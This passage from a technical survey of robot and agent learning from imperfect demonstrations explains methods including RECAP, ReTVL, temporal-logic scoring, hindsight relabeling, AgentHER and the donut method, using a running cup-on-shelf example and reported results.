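Frans and colleagues also apply the idea without a value function, using the goal in place of the label. Their learner compares the actions it predicts with and without the goal as an input, then exaggerates the difference. This sometimes achieved twice the success rate of ordinary cloning with the goal as an input.

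#### What happens to the bad actions

An older way to use advantages is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each action with a weight of $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ controls how much the weights differ. The two actions in the cup example have advantages of 10 and −100, so with $\lambda = 20$ they get weights of 1.65 and 0.007. The network learns almost nothing from the second action, although that action may contain useful information about how the arm moves and what a slipping cup looks like.

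RECAP gives both full weight in training. The negative label marks which of them to avoid, so the network can learn from the slip without becoming more likely to repeat it in deployment. Physical Intelligence keeps everything because, it says, large models generalize best when they have a lot of data. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for handling objects on a desktop, uses RECAP but trains its policy only on successful attempts, though its value function also learns from failures.

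#### Results on real robots

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. The tasks had time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, and human raters judged each attempt by several measures of quality. The main baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

Adding the robot's own attempts and the expert corrections more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) for espresso and for a varied mix of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on these tasks. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Throughput for T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no corrections. Box assembly got slower in the first round, but throughput doubled in the second.

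Part of this gain presumably comes from having more data, regardless of the labels. The team's comparison on equal data is more informative about the labels, although it covers only T-shirts and shorts. In that comparison, AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short of RECAP. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) add that performance on this task dropped when they trained on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts.

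In another experiment, the baseline policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

Outside comparisons with RECAP are still limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which trains robots to recover from mistakes, used an open-source reproduction of RECAP because no official code was available. The comparison left out RECAP's cycle of practice and retraining, and the two methods learned from different kinds of data, so the results do not show which method is better.

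### Learning that progress can fall and recover

RECAP's training targets make some mistakes hard to detect. In a successful attempt, the number of remaining steps falls by one at every step, even while the person fumbles a grasp. The predicted value can dip at the fumble only if the network has learned from other attempts that fumbles lead to delay or failure.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, address this with a method called ReTVL, which learns from retries. A person watches each training demonstration and marks the moment when a correction begins, such as when the gripper reopens after a missed grasp. The value function then trains on pairs of moments around the mark. Its value should be lowest close to the mark, because that is where the situation has become bad enough to need fixing, and higher up to 2.4 seconds before and after it. For a pair in which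 $h^+$ should have a higher value than $h^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight $w$ shrinks as $h^+$ gets further from the mark, and $T$ is 0.1. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5 in the right order, the loss is $0.31w$. If they are the wrong way round, it is $1.31w$. Away from retries, the value function still learns ordinary progress from 0 to 1, which keeps its overall scale sensible.

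Marking a demonstration took 43 seconds on average. Three annotators placed the start of a correction within about 0.2 seconds of one another, but differed by 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on when the mistake began and when the recovery ended. The method therefore uses only the start of the correction.

Qin and colleagues trained the value function on 30 marked demonstrations per task and tested it on 20 others. It gave the moments before a mistake a higher value than the retry in 74% of cases, compared with 30% for their implementation of RECAP's value function. A value function trained on progress targets with hand-drawn dips reached 49%, so learning by comparison accounts for much of the benefit.

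They then used the value function to weight a larger set of imperfect demonstrations for behavioral cloning. A short stretch of actions with average progress gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with progress two standard deviations below average gets zero. The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task.

| Task | All demonstrations weighted equally | Weights from RECAP's value function | Weights from ReTVL |
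|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

With so few trials, the gaps on single tasks are uncertain. On the spoon task, for example, the two weighted methods had 17 and 13 successes. But the methods rank in the same order on all four tasks, and the weights are consistent with that order. Actions that a person had marked as bad got an average weight of 0.54 from RECAP's value function and 0.11 from ReTVL. The middle column tests only part of RECAP, because these policies did not receive the labels as input or practice on the robot.

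The marks cover only small, recoverable errors. Qin and colleagues left out collisions, irreversible drops and long detours such as picking up the wrong object. In the cup example, the learner could learn from retries about a fumbled grip, but not about the laptop or the wrong shelf.

### Scoring against a formal specification

A learned value function needs examples of success and failure. If someone can write the goal as a formula, a program can score each demonstration directly. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a language for describing how measurements should behave over time. Its two most useful operators are $G$, "at every moment", and $F$, "at some moment". The cup task could be

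$$\varphi_1 = G(d_{\text{laptop}} \geq 10\text{ cm}), \qquad \varphi_2 = F(d_{\text{shelf}} \leq 5\text{ cm})$$

where $d_{\text{laptop}}$ is the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop and $d_{\text{shelf}}$ its distance from the target spot on the top shelf.

Each formula gives a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For $G$ it is the worst margin at any moment, and for $F$ it is the best. A trajectory that brings the cup no closer than 18 cm to the laptop satisfies $\varphi_1$ with a robustness of +8, and one that takes the cup directly over the laptop violates it with a robustness of −10.

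Puranic and colleagues separate hard requirements, such as safety, from soft ones that depend on them, such as reaching the goal or being quick. They weight each requirement by the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on, then use a softmax function to convert these weights into shares. The laptop rule gets 0.73 and the shelf requirement gets 0.27. A demonstration's score is the sum of its robustness values, weighted by these shares.

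In the following table the distances are invented, and the last column limits each robustness value to between −5 and +5 before adding.

| Demonstration | Laptop rule | Top shelf | Score | Score with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route to the top shelf | +8 | +4 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Route over the laptop | −10 | +4 | −6.2 | −2.6 |
| Delivery to the middle shelf | +30 | −30 | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| Dropped cup | +15 | −55 | −3.8 | 2.3 |

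Without bounds on the values, the middle shelf ranks highest, because staying far from the laptop makes up for missing the goal. Puranic and colleagues say that one can bound the values to put them on similar scales, and doing so is essential in this example.

The method then turns the scores into rewards for reinforcement learning. If a demonstration meets every hard requirement, the method spreads its score over the situations along its path. If it breaks one, the method penalizes only the situations where the violation happens, because the others may also belong to a good path. In the laptop crossings, it penalizes the seconds above the laptop but not the grasp or the final placement. The method adds up these rewards, giving higher-ranked demonstrations more influence. During practice, the learner also checks its own path against the hard requirements and stops any attempt that violates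 one.

On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, the method recovered an accurate reward from two good demonstrations and one bad one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning needed at least 60 optimal demonstrations to recover an approximate reward. In a larger game about crossing a frozen lake, the method used 5 demonstrations and the standard approach used 800. Much of this advantage comes from the formulas, which already specify what to reach and what to avoid, while the standard approach has to infer both. Both worlds are also tiny, with a limited set of positions, whereas in a kitchen, measuring the distance to a laptop may require a trained vision system.

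### When the goal or the value function is wrong

All these methods judge demonstrations against the goal, so an error in the goal can make them rate good demonstrations as bad. Suppose the raters in a RECAP-style system check only whether the cup reached the top shelf. The laptop crossings are shorter than the safe routes, so they have the higher return. If the threshold passes the top 20% of the ten demonstrations, both crossings get positive labels and all four safe routes get negative ones. A policy given the positive label would then cross the laptop almost every time, while a plain clone would do so in 20% of its attempts.

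If the raters counted a crossing as a failure, the safe routes would get the positive labels. The collar experiment suggests that the policy would learn either criterion efficiently, so the choice of criterion is very important.

The Q-filter can fail in the same way. Suppose the policy has learned to cross the laptop and is 60 steps from the shelf, with a discount of 0.99 per step. Taking one step of the safe detour and then turning back toward the laptop might add two steps, which lowers the estimated return from 0.547 to 0.536. That small drop is enough for the filter to stop the policy from imitating the detour. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that the filter rejects a demonstrated action only if the policy's own choice is clearly better. A tolerance of 5% would keep the detour, but the reward would still favor crossing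 the laptop, so it would conflict with the imitation training.

A value function can also be wrong when the goal is right. The critic in a Q-filter estimates what will happen if the learner's own policy takes over after the demonstrated action. If an expert turns the gripper to prepare for a difficult placement that the learner cannot yet finish, the critic will rate the preparation as useless. RECAP has a milder version of this problem. It counts what the expert achieves in the next 50 steps, but after that it uses the average result in the data.

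Qin and colleagues measured how often such errors occur on their four tasks. ReTVL and RECAP's value function gave zero weight to 14.6% and 15.0% of the good stretches in successful demonstrations, respectively. A general-purpose reward model called Robometer wrongly rejected only 8.5%, but it kept 90% of the stretches that people marked as harmful.

RECAP's labels don't show this uncertainty. Its value function predicts a range of possible outcomes, but the method averages them and uses the result to label each action positive or negative, so an action just below the threshold gets the same label as a disastrous one. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and the labeling scheme are practical choices that still need systematic testing.

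None of these scores can show that the goal is misspecified, meaning that pursuing it would not bring about what the person wants. If the three people who used the middle shelf knew that the top one was loose, their demonstrations would still score badly, and so would any more like them. RECAP does give positive labels to the demonstrations in the first round of fine-tuning and to all expert corrections, whatever their advantage. If an expert took over mid-attempt and steered the cup to the middle shelf, the expert's actions would get positive labels. But if the robot made the same movements by itself, a rater following the instruction would record a failure, and the actions that led to it would probably get negative labels.

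## Relabeling a missed attempt with the outcome it reached

If the instruction names a different shelf, a rater judging by that instruction marks an attempt that puts the cup on the middle shelf as a failure. But the recording is still a good demonstration of how to put a cup there. Hindsight relabeling therefore labels the attempt as a success at the outcome it reached.

The method needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input alongside the current situation. It has four steps:

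1. Someone attempts a goal $g$, such as a cup on the top shelf.
2. The attempt ends at a different outcome $g'$, a cup on the middle shelf.
3. The learner stores a copy of the attempt with $g$ replaced by $g'$.
4. The policy trains on the copy as an example of how to reach $g'$.

Relabeling works because the goal doesn't affect the physics. The same arm movements would have put the cup in the same place whatever the instruction was. The learner also needs a way to tell which goal a situation satisfies, which is easy when the goal is a position that a sensor can measure.

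### Three ways to use the relabeled copy

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), in 2017. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) explains that the learner stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a situation the attempt reached later, and recalculates the reward for the second copy. The learner then trains on both copies with reinforcement learning. Suppose a delivery to the middle shelf takes 70 steps, the reward is 1 on arrival, and the discount is 0.99 per step. The return is zero under the original goal, so the learner can't tell which actions were useful. Under the relabeled goal, the return is about 0.5.

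The usual strategy takes the new goal from a random later moment in the same attempt, which need not be the end. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) reports that learners typically relabel 80% of each training batch this way. Early in training, most of the new goals are easy enough to reach with random movements. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that the new goals get closer to the intended ones as the policy improves, so the learner gets a curriculum that nobody had to design.

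Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021, has no reward. It treats every relabeled attempt as an expert demonstration and copies its actions:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g')}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g')\right]$$

This is behavioral cloning with the intended goal replaced by $g'$, the goal the attempt reached. It is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, but it does not compare different ways of reaching $g'$.

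A third method, goalGAIL, relabels an expert's demonstrations as well as the learner's own attempts. It combines HER with the adversarial imitation described earlier, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019, *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*). A demonstration that carries a block from A to C by way of B also shows how to get from A to B, so relabeling turns 20 demonstrations into many more examples. In a simulation of four connected rooms, a clone trained without relabeling could not reach many of the places the demonstrations had passed through.

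HER alone learned slowly in these tests because random movement rarely gets past bottlenecks such as doorways and grasps. GAIL alone learned quickly but then stopped improving. The combination learned faster than HER and eventually outperformed the demonstrator.

Relabeling a demonstration assumes that it takes the fastest route between any two points along it, which is false for a jerky or roundabout delivery. Ding and colleagues therefore tested imperfect experts by replacing 10% to 50% of their actions with random ones, depending on the task, and adding noise to the remaining actions in three of the four tasks. Adding behavioral cloning to HER then helped very little, while goalGAIL still learned well from the demonstrations. They suggest that a discriminator can reward any movement in roughly the right direction, whereas cloning trains the policy to copy the exact action. However, these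 errors were random, and a discriminator would still learn to reward a consistent error, such as always stopping at the wrong shelf.

### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

Relabeling began as a practical trick, but Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that it is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. They ask which goal would best explain an attempt $\tau$ if the attempt had been a good one. Applying Bayes' rule to the noisily rational model gives

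$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(g)\,\exp\left(R_g(\tau) - \log Z(g)\right)$$

where $P(g)$ is how likely the goal was beforehand, $R_g(\tau)$ is the attempt's return under that goal, and $Z(g)$ measures how easy it is to get a high return under it.

Let the return be 0 if the attempt ends at $g$ and minus infinity if it ends anywhere else. Every goal the attempt missed then has probability 0, so the outcome it reached has probability 1, which is what relabeling assumes.

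A penalty of minus infinity implicitly assumes that the demonstrator never misses. Applied to the three cups, the formula assigns probability 1 to the people having wanted the middle shelf, even if $P(g)$ strongly favors the top shelf because the instruction named it. This does no harm when the label is used only to teach the policy what the movements achieve, but it is a very weak claim about what the people wanted. Inferring their intentions requires a model of how people miss. Eysenbach and colleagues say that this reward is rarely the measure of success that people care about.

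The general formula also allows relabeling for tasks other than reaching a position. Suppose an attempt has a return of 8 for "move the cup" and 5 for "put the cup on a shelf". Choosing the higher return would give nearly every attempt the first label, because moving a cup is easy. If $\log Z$ is 7.5 for the easy task and 2 for the harder one, subtracting it from the returns gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 3. If both tasks were equally likely beforehand, the shelf label is then about 12 times as likely as the other.

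### What three cups on the middle shelf can teach

Relabeling turns the three deliveries into successful demonstrations for the middle shelf. If the learner also uses intermediate positions as goals, it gets examples of lifting the cup off the table and of holding it at various heights. The dropped cup becomes useful too, because every position before the slip is a goal that the attempt reached. (So is the floor, which means that the robot also learns how to drop a cup on request.)

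None of these examples shows the last stretch from the middle shelf to the top one. The six other demonstrations do show it, but a robot without them would have to find it through practice. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay* warns that HER still depends on random exploration reaching the intended goal, and that the chance of this falls exponentially with distance. If the robot has a 50% chance of gaining each 10 cm of height, it gains 40 cm in about 6% of its attempts and 80 cm in about 0.4%. Relabeling improves these odds over time, because each new height becomes a goal the robot can practice.

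How much carries over to the top shelf also depends on how the policy represents goals. If the goal is a height in centimeters, a network that has learned to reach 60, 80 and 100 cm may do reasonably well at 120 cm. If the shelves are labeled "goal 1" and "goal 2", less of what it learned about one will apply to the other.

If the people avoided the top shelf because it was loose, relabeling preserves a skill the robot will need once someone corrects the instruction. But relabeling doesn't show that the instruction needs correcting, so a robot told to use the top shelf will still try to.

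### When luck looks like skill

Relabeling can mislead the learner when the same action has different results on different occasions. Suppose a shelf has ten marked spots, and a robot can either place a cup or throw it. Placing puts the cup on the requested spot 30% of the time and otherwise leaves it on the table. Throwing lands it on one of the ten spots at random. The robot tries each method 100 times for each spot and stores every attempt twice, as HER does. These are its records for spot 3:

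| | Placing | Throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 100, with 30 successes | 100, with 10 successes |
| Relabeled records | 30, all successes | 100, all successes |
| Apparent success rate | 46% | 55% |
| True success rate | 30% | 10% |

A tenth of all 1,000 throws landed on spot 3, whichever spot was requested, so there are 100 relabeled throws for that spot. The robot learns to favor throwing, even though throwing works only a third as often.

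*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER can overestimate a lucky action in this way and gives an example in which HER learns to choose that action every time. The paper also proves that HER has no such bias when each action has only one possible result, which helps explain why it works well in many simulated robot tasks. This guarantee does not fully cover real grippers, because they sometimes slip.

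*ARCHER* (2018) traces the bias to an assumption that the policy would have taken the same action if it had been given the other goal. It gives relabeled and real experience different rewards to counter the bias. *USHER* (2022) instead reweights the relabeled experience to remove the bias, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments where actions have random results.

### When imitating relabeled successes makes a policy worse

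Another problem with GCSL is that it mixes attempts at different goals. Suppose a robot gets 100 requests for the top shelf and 100 for the middle one. For the top shelf it lifts slowly, which always works. For the middle shelf it lifts fast, which works half the time and otherwise overshoots to the top. Overall, it succeeds in 75% of requests.

After relabeling, the robot has 150 examples of reaching the top shelf, of which 100 are slow lifts and 50 are fast lifts that overshot. A policy cloned from this data uses the fast lift for a third of top-shelf requests, so its success rate there falls from 100% to 83%. Its success rate for the middle shelf stays at 50%, so the overall rate falls to 67%, even though every relabeled example did reach the top shelf.

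*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the general case and shows that existing methods of this type do not necessarily improve the policy, but that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) seems to contradict this by proving that imitating only the attempts that achieved the desired outcome cannot make a policy worse, provided the imitation is exact. The shelf example suggests how both results can hold. If the robot imitates only the attempts where it was asked for the top shelf and reached it, all 100 examples are slow lifts and the policy gets no worse. The harmful examples came from requests for the middle shelf. Imitating only successes can still achieve very little, and Russo shows that when it fails, it barely changes the policy. In the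 example, the robot would keep using the fast lift for the middle shelf and keep succeeding half the time.

### Putting the negative evidence back

Relabeling every attempt also discards the evidence that the actions were wrong for the original goal. If a robot always goes to the middle shelf when told to use the top one, GCSL records every attempt as a success. HER loses less of this evidence because it also keeps each attempt with its original goal and its reward of zero.

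Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, add the missing evidence to GCSL with a method called GCSL-NF, for "negative feedback". Its network estimates the probability $p_\theta$ that an action leads to a given goal. It trains on each attempt twice. For the relabeled goal, the target probability is 1. For the original goal, the target is a similarity score $p_\varphi(s_T, g)$ between the final situation $s_T$ and the goal:

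$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(p_\theta(\text{success at } g \mid s_t,a_t),\; p_\varphi(s_T,g)\big)\right]$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target, and the factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ reduces the weight of actions taken long before the end. Suppose the similarity between a cup on the middle shelf and a cup on the top shelf is 0.05. If the network predicted a 90% chance that the action would lead to the top shelf, the loss before discounting would be 2.19. A prediction of 5% would give a loss of 0.20. The same action keeps its target of 1 for the middle shelf.

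A second network learns the similarity score from the robot's own experience. It learns to rate two situations as similar if they occur within a few steps of each other in the same attempt, and as different if they are further apart or come from different attempts. This avoids mistakes that straight-line distance would cause, such as treating points on opposite sides of a wall as close.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in a simulated navigation task with an obstacle. The policy got stuck when trained only on relabeled successes, improved slowly with only negative feedback, and did best with both. In another test, they first trained the policy to always move right, then gave it goals in all directions. With GCSL, the policy kept moving right, because relabeling turned each rightward trip into a success at some goal on the right. With GCSL-NF, it almost fully recovered.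 These are small simulated tasks, mostly in two dimensions. On a standard block-pushing task with continuous actions, GCSL-NF only tied with the best alternative.

The negative signal also lowers the estimates for every action in a failed attempt, including a good grasp, and the method relies on the discount and on other attempts to correct this. The next section covers methods that learn from failures more selectively.

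When there is a fixed list of goals and a program can check each one, a learner doesn't have to choose which goal to relabel with. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, update the estimates for every goal after every step, so one attempt is a positive example for some goals and a negative one for others. In a video game with 512 goals, this slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one goal at a time, because a single network outputs the values for all the goals. The method did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than ordinary methods on easy ones. Using the network to teach a conventional policy fixed this.

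### When the goal is an instruction

Relabeling an attempt with a language goal requires an English instruction that the attempt satisfied. A sensor can measure where a cup ended up but can't provide that instruction, so these methods use another model to write it, and the model can be wrong.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed attempts by language model agents that use websites and software tools. One model classifies the failure and rejects attempts with serious errors, such as invented observations. The next step lists what the agent achieved, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a request that the attempt would fully satisfy. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks whether the attempt satisfies that request. Both models must report a confidence of at least 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries. A fallback can also accept a request when GPT-4o-mini's confidence is slightly below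 0.5 and Qwen has not approved it.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested on 200 other tasks. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures without relabeling | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random requests as labels | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

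Across four models and two benchmarks, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The result for random requests suggests that accurate labels account for most, but not all, of the gain in the table, since even wrong labels beat training on successes alone.

Human annotators judged 2.9% of the accepted labels invalid, compared with 5.9% when only one model judged them and 15.0% with no confidence threshold. The samples were small, with about 4 invalid labels out of 137 for two judges and 10 out of 169 for one, so the benefit of the second judge is uncertain. The benefit of the threshold is clearer, because removing it lowered the success rate by 4.2 points, even though more than a third of the labels the filter rejected were valid.

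AgentHER also keeps some evidence about the original goal. Part of its training teaches the model that the attempt fits the new request better than the old one. Removing this part lowered performance by 2.5 points.

#### Relabeling a robot's failures from video

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) applies relabeling to vision-language-action models during reinforcement learning. Its baseline, GRPO, runs a group of attempts at one instruction and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

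Their method picks one failed attempt and shows its video to a vision-language model with a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction for what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. The model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unsure. Suppose the original instruction was to put a green container in a bowl, but two attempts put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. Under the new instruction "put the tape in the bowl", those two have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, which gives the policy a training signal.

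The robot chose its actions while following a different instruction from the new label, the mismatch that *ARCHER* identified. An exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios for every step, and in these long attempts the median product was about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues therefore correct each step separately and accept a small bias.

On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark whose instructions differ from those in the demonstrations, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm, success on the green container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

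The labels had to be accurate. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, shuffling the new instructions between groups of attempts reduced the success rate from 94% to 0%. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer also reduced the gains. Simply imitating relabeled attempts did badly, which fits the theory above. At an early point in training on one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, an adapted imitation method had reached 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the full method.

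The real robot's failures also show how relabeling can help with a goal the robot has not reached. At first the arm often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. Relabeling those attempts as tape tasks helped it connect the word with the object. In the same way, learning what "middle shelf" refers to might help a robot understand "top shelf", though it would still have to find the extra movement. But the attempts need some variety, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive failures leave few useful instructions to recover.

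#### Running the new task to check the label

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a summary of a failed attempt and writes a task that the agent's behavior would solve. The agent then tests this new label by attempting the task from scratch, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. About half of these new attempts pass. BREW turns the attempts into written advice that the agent looks up during later tasks, rather than retraining the agent.

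Relabeling raised BREW's success rate from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. It also increased the number of model calls used to build the advice by about 40%, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts to learn from. With only 20 to 30 tasks in the training sets, relabeling added roughly 10 to 15 attempts.

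Kirtania and colleagues argue that a model extracts advice about what went wrong from an attempt labeled a failure, but advice about what to do from the same attempt relabeled as a success.

### When a broken constraint becomes a success

A relabeler can turn almost any failure into a success by leaving out the part of the request that the attempt did not satisfy. In one of Ding's examples, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has vegan menus and is open on Sundays after 9 pm, and the agent finds none. The new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the judges' explanation describes the missing conditions as "satisfied vacuously". AgentHER classified 30.7% of the WebArena failures as constraint violations, which it treats as minor errors worth keeping.

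Dropping a condition from a restaurant search is harmless, but the same procedure could label the two laptop crossings "Put the cup on the top shelf" and record them as flawless successes. The checking model would not flag the missing condition, because it compares the attempt only with the new request. Ding's human annotators did not see the original request either, so the 2.9% error rate does not count such omissions.

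How much this matters depends on whether people state the constraint in each request. If every request mentions the laptop, the policy can learn to behave differently when the rule is stated. If the constraint is a standing rule that nobody repeats, the robot learns to break it from the relabeled examples.

One remedy is to check the constraint on relabeled copies too. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that a simulated vehicle must pass through a certain corner on its way across a square. GCSL-NF discarded relabeled segments that skipped the corner and treated the whole attempt as a negative example. When they trained HER on the same task, they had to subtract the penalty from the relabeled copies as well. Otherwise, a path that skipped the corner would still count as a success for reaching its own endpoint.

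They also tested a danger zone by setting the target probability to zero for any action that would enter it, whatever the goal. Most of the resulting policies reached their goals and avoided the center of the zone even after the researchers switched off all safety interventions, though the method gives no formal guarantee. In the cup example, this method would penalize only the seconds the cup spends above the laptop, as the formal specifications described earlier do, but it would apply to every goal at once.

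## Learning from failed attempts what to avoid

Relabeling finds another goal for which a failed attempt is a good example. The attempt also shows one way to miss the original goal. The simplest way to learn from this is to run behavioral cloning in reverse on the failures, so that training raises the probability of actions in successful attempts and lowers the probability of actions in failed ones.

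*Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) presents a robot-learning method that scores each attempt +1 or −1, then moves the policy toward whole successful trajectories and away from whole failed ones. The paper compares a failed attempt to a dead end in a maze, which nobody should enter twice. But a dead end often shares its first corridors with the way out, so a robot that avoided the entire failed route would also avoid corridors it needs.

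Suppose all ten cup demonstrations begin with the same reach, and each of the four failures counts $\lambda$ times as much as each of the six attempts that got to the top shelf. If $p$ is the probability that the policy makes this reach, training maximizes

$$(6 - 4\lambda)\log p$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the policy still learns the reach, but with a third of the weight that the successes alone would give it. At $\lambda = 2$ the coefficient is −2, so training pushes the robot away from the reach, even though every success requires it. This push has no limit, because $\log p$ falls without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

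*InT* (2026) located the first error in language models' failed attempts at reasoning problems and found that many correct steps may come before it. *PGPO* (2026) points out that every action in a group of failed attempts gets the same credit if the final outcome is the only training signal. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a case in which a model's call to a software tool fails, the model retries successfully, and the final answer is still wrong. Training then penalizes the successful retry along with the failed call.

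### The donut method

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) considered what a robot could learn if every demonstration had failed. They assume that the person is attempting the task and trying to correct earlier failures (*Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, 2011). The robot copies the movement where the failed attempts agree, because it is probably right there, and explores where they differ, because the person was probably still looking for the right movement.

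Ordinary imitation might fit a bell curve to the demonstrated velocities in each situation and use the mean. The donut distribution can put a hole at the mean by subtracting a narrow bell curve from a wider one with the same center:

$$D(x) = 2\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu, \Sigma/r_\alpha^2\right) - \mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu, \Sigma/r_\beta^2\right), \qquad r_\alpha < r_\beta$$

Here $x$ is a velocity, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of the demonstrated velocities. $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$ depend on how much the demonstrations vary. When they vary little, the distribution is close to a bell curve, and the robot moves much as the person did. When they vary a lot, the probability at the mean approaches zero, and the most likely velocities lie some distance to either side, up to a chosen maximum. In two dimensions these velocities form a ring, which gives the method its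 name. After each of its own failed attempts, the robot updates the model and tries again.

*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) tested the method on two tasks, each with a single moving joint. In one, the arm struck the overhanging part of a foam block from below to make it stand on end. The block fell back if the arm struck too gently and toppled over if it struck too hard. In the other, the arm used a catapult to launch a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. The robot started from two failed demonstrations and received no score for its attempts. On average, it stood the block on end after 4.2 attempts and hit the basket after 6.7.

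They also compared the donut method with PoWER, a reinforcement learning algorithm, after giving both methods a score for each attempt. The donut method needed an average of 4.3 attempts for the block and 7.7 for the basket, while PoWER needed 4.6 and 11.0. These averages may not differ significantly, but the donut method's results varied much less, probably because it explored only where the demonstrations disagreed. People learning the same tasks needed 5.2 and 3.5 attempts.

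The idea did not scale well to harder simulated tests. Grollman and Billard used a distribution with low probability around each failed attempt, but searching around the person's last attempt worked better overall. Starting from one person's 33 failures, the simpler search took 51 attempts, compared with 135 using the distribution. Starting from another person's 8 failures, it took about 65,000, compared with about 274,000. A cluster of failures is ambiguous because the person may have thought success was close or may have already exhausted that area.

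The donut method would also copy a consistent error, such as three deliveries to the middle shelf, almost unchanged because the attempts vary so little. A single donut can also put its hole over the right speed, which may be near the mean when one attempt is too slow and another too fast. Brown and colleagues describe the 2011 work as requiring someone to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots by hand, although the 2012 experiments gave the robot no such information.

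### Matching successes and separating from failures

Inverse reinforcement learning from failure, which Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson published in 2016, uses successes as well. It describes each attempt by a list of features, such as the final height of the cup or its distance from the lamp, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The policy has to match the average features of the successes while differing from those of the failures. One can write the optimization as

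$$\max_{\pi,w,z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu_\pi = \mu_{\text{success}}, \qquad \mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{failure}} = z$$

Each $\mu$ is a list of average features, and $z$ is the difference between the policy's features and those of the failures. $H$ measures how random the policy is, so the method adds no more structure than the demonstrations require. The weights $w$ are the part of the reward that comes from the failures, and the best choice for a given $z$ is $w = z/\lambda$. If successes and failures involve the same reach, the difference for that feature is zero and the failures add nothing to its reward. If they end at different heights, height gets a weight proportional to the difference.

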